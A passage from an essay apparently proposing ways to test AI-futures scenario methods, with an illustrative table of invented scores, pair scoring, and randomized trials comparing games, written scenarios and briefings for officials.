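The subtraction stops a team from winning by including everything. The table uses invented results in which ten of the 40 events happen.

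| Set | Events included | Of these, happened | Coverage | False alarms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four contrasting stories | 12 | 5 | 50% | 23% | 27 |
| One detailed story | 6 | 3 | 30% | 10% | 20 |
| Every combination of drivers | 40 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Extending current trends | 8 | 4 | 40% | 13% | 27 |

In this example, the four stories cover more of what happened than a simple extension of current trends does, but they score no better. Without that comparison, the organisers might have thought 50% was a good score.

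The judges should also score pairs of events, because people who favour networks and games say these methods capture interactions. If ten events happen, they form 45 pairs, and a set of scenarios would get credit for a pair only if both events occur in the same scenario. Role-play might do poorly on single events but well on pairs.

The test would need several teams for each method, since one brilliant team could make a poor method look good. It would also need many questions, so that one lucky guess, such as the fast pace of Intelligence Rising, could not decide the result. The judges should score the sets more than once, because AI 2027 looked too fast at the end of 2025 and slightly slow eleven months later. Even with 40 events, a single war or financial crash could settle a dozen at once, so they would not be 40 independent trials.

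Green's method would give quicker answers. He called for more research on conflicts that are still unresolved, and disputes between AI companies, regulators and governments would provide examples. Someone with no stake in the result would describe each dispute and list the possible decisions in advance. Role-players and experienced forecasters would then predict the same decisions, and most of the outcomes would be known within months.

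### Randomly assigning people

Scoring scenarios does not show whether they help the people who use them. To test that, researchers could randomly assign several hundred officials to a game, a written scenario or an ordinary briefing. All three groups should get the same facts and spend the same amount of time, or researchers may attribute to the game an effect that came from information a ten-page memo could have supplied. Random assignment matters because people who come to AI games mostly hear about them by word of mouth and often already work in the field.

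A month later, everyone would forecast the same set of near-term events and respond to a crisis that none of the exercises had covered. Graders who did not know each person's group would judge the responses, for instance by whether the plan still worked when an assumption failed. The researchers could also ask for the probabilities of several mutually exclusive outcomes and check whether they add up to more than 100%, which would show whether the game or the story had produced the inflation Tetlock found.

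Suppose half of the people who receive a briefing choose a plan that works in several futures, compared with 65% of those who play a game. A study would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. People who play together influence one another, so the game group should probably be twice as large, or about 30 games with 12 players each. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising have already run more games than that.

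Organisers who don't want to turn officials away could use a waiting list. Half of the applicants, chosen at random, would play in the spring and the rest in the autumn, and researchers would compare the two groups during the summer. After a year, the researchers could check whether the officials' departments had acted, for example by signing a second supplier or testing an emergency plan.
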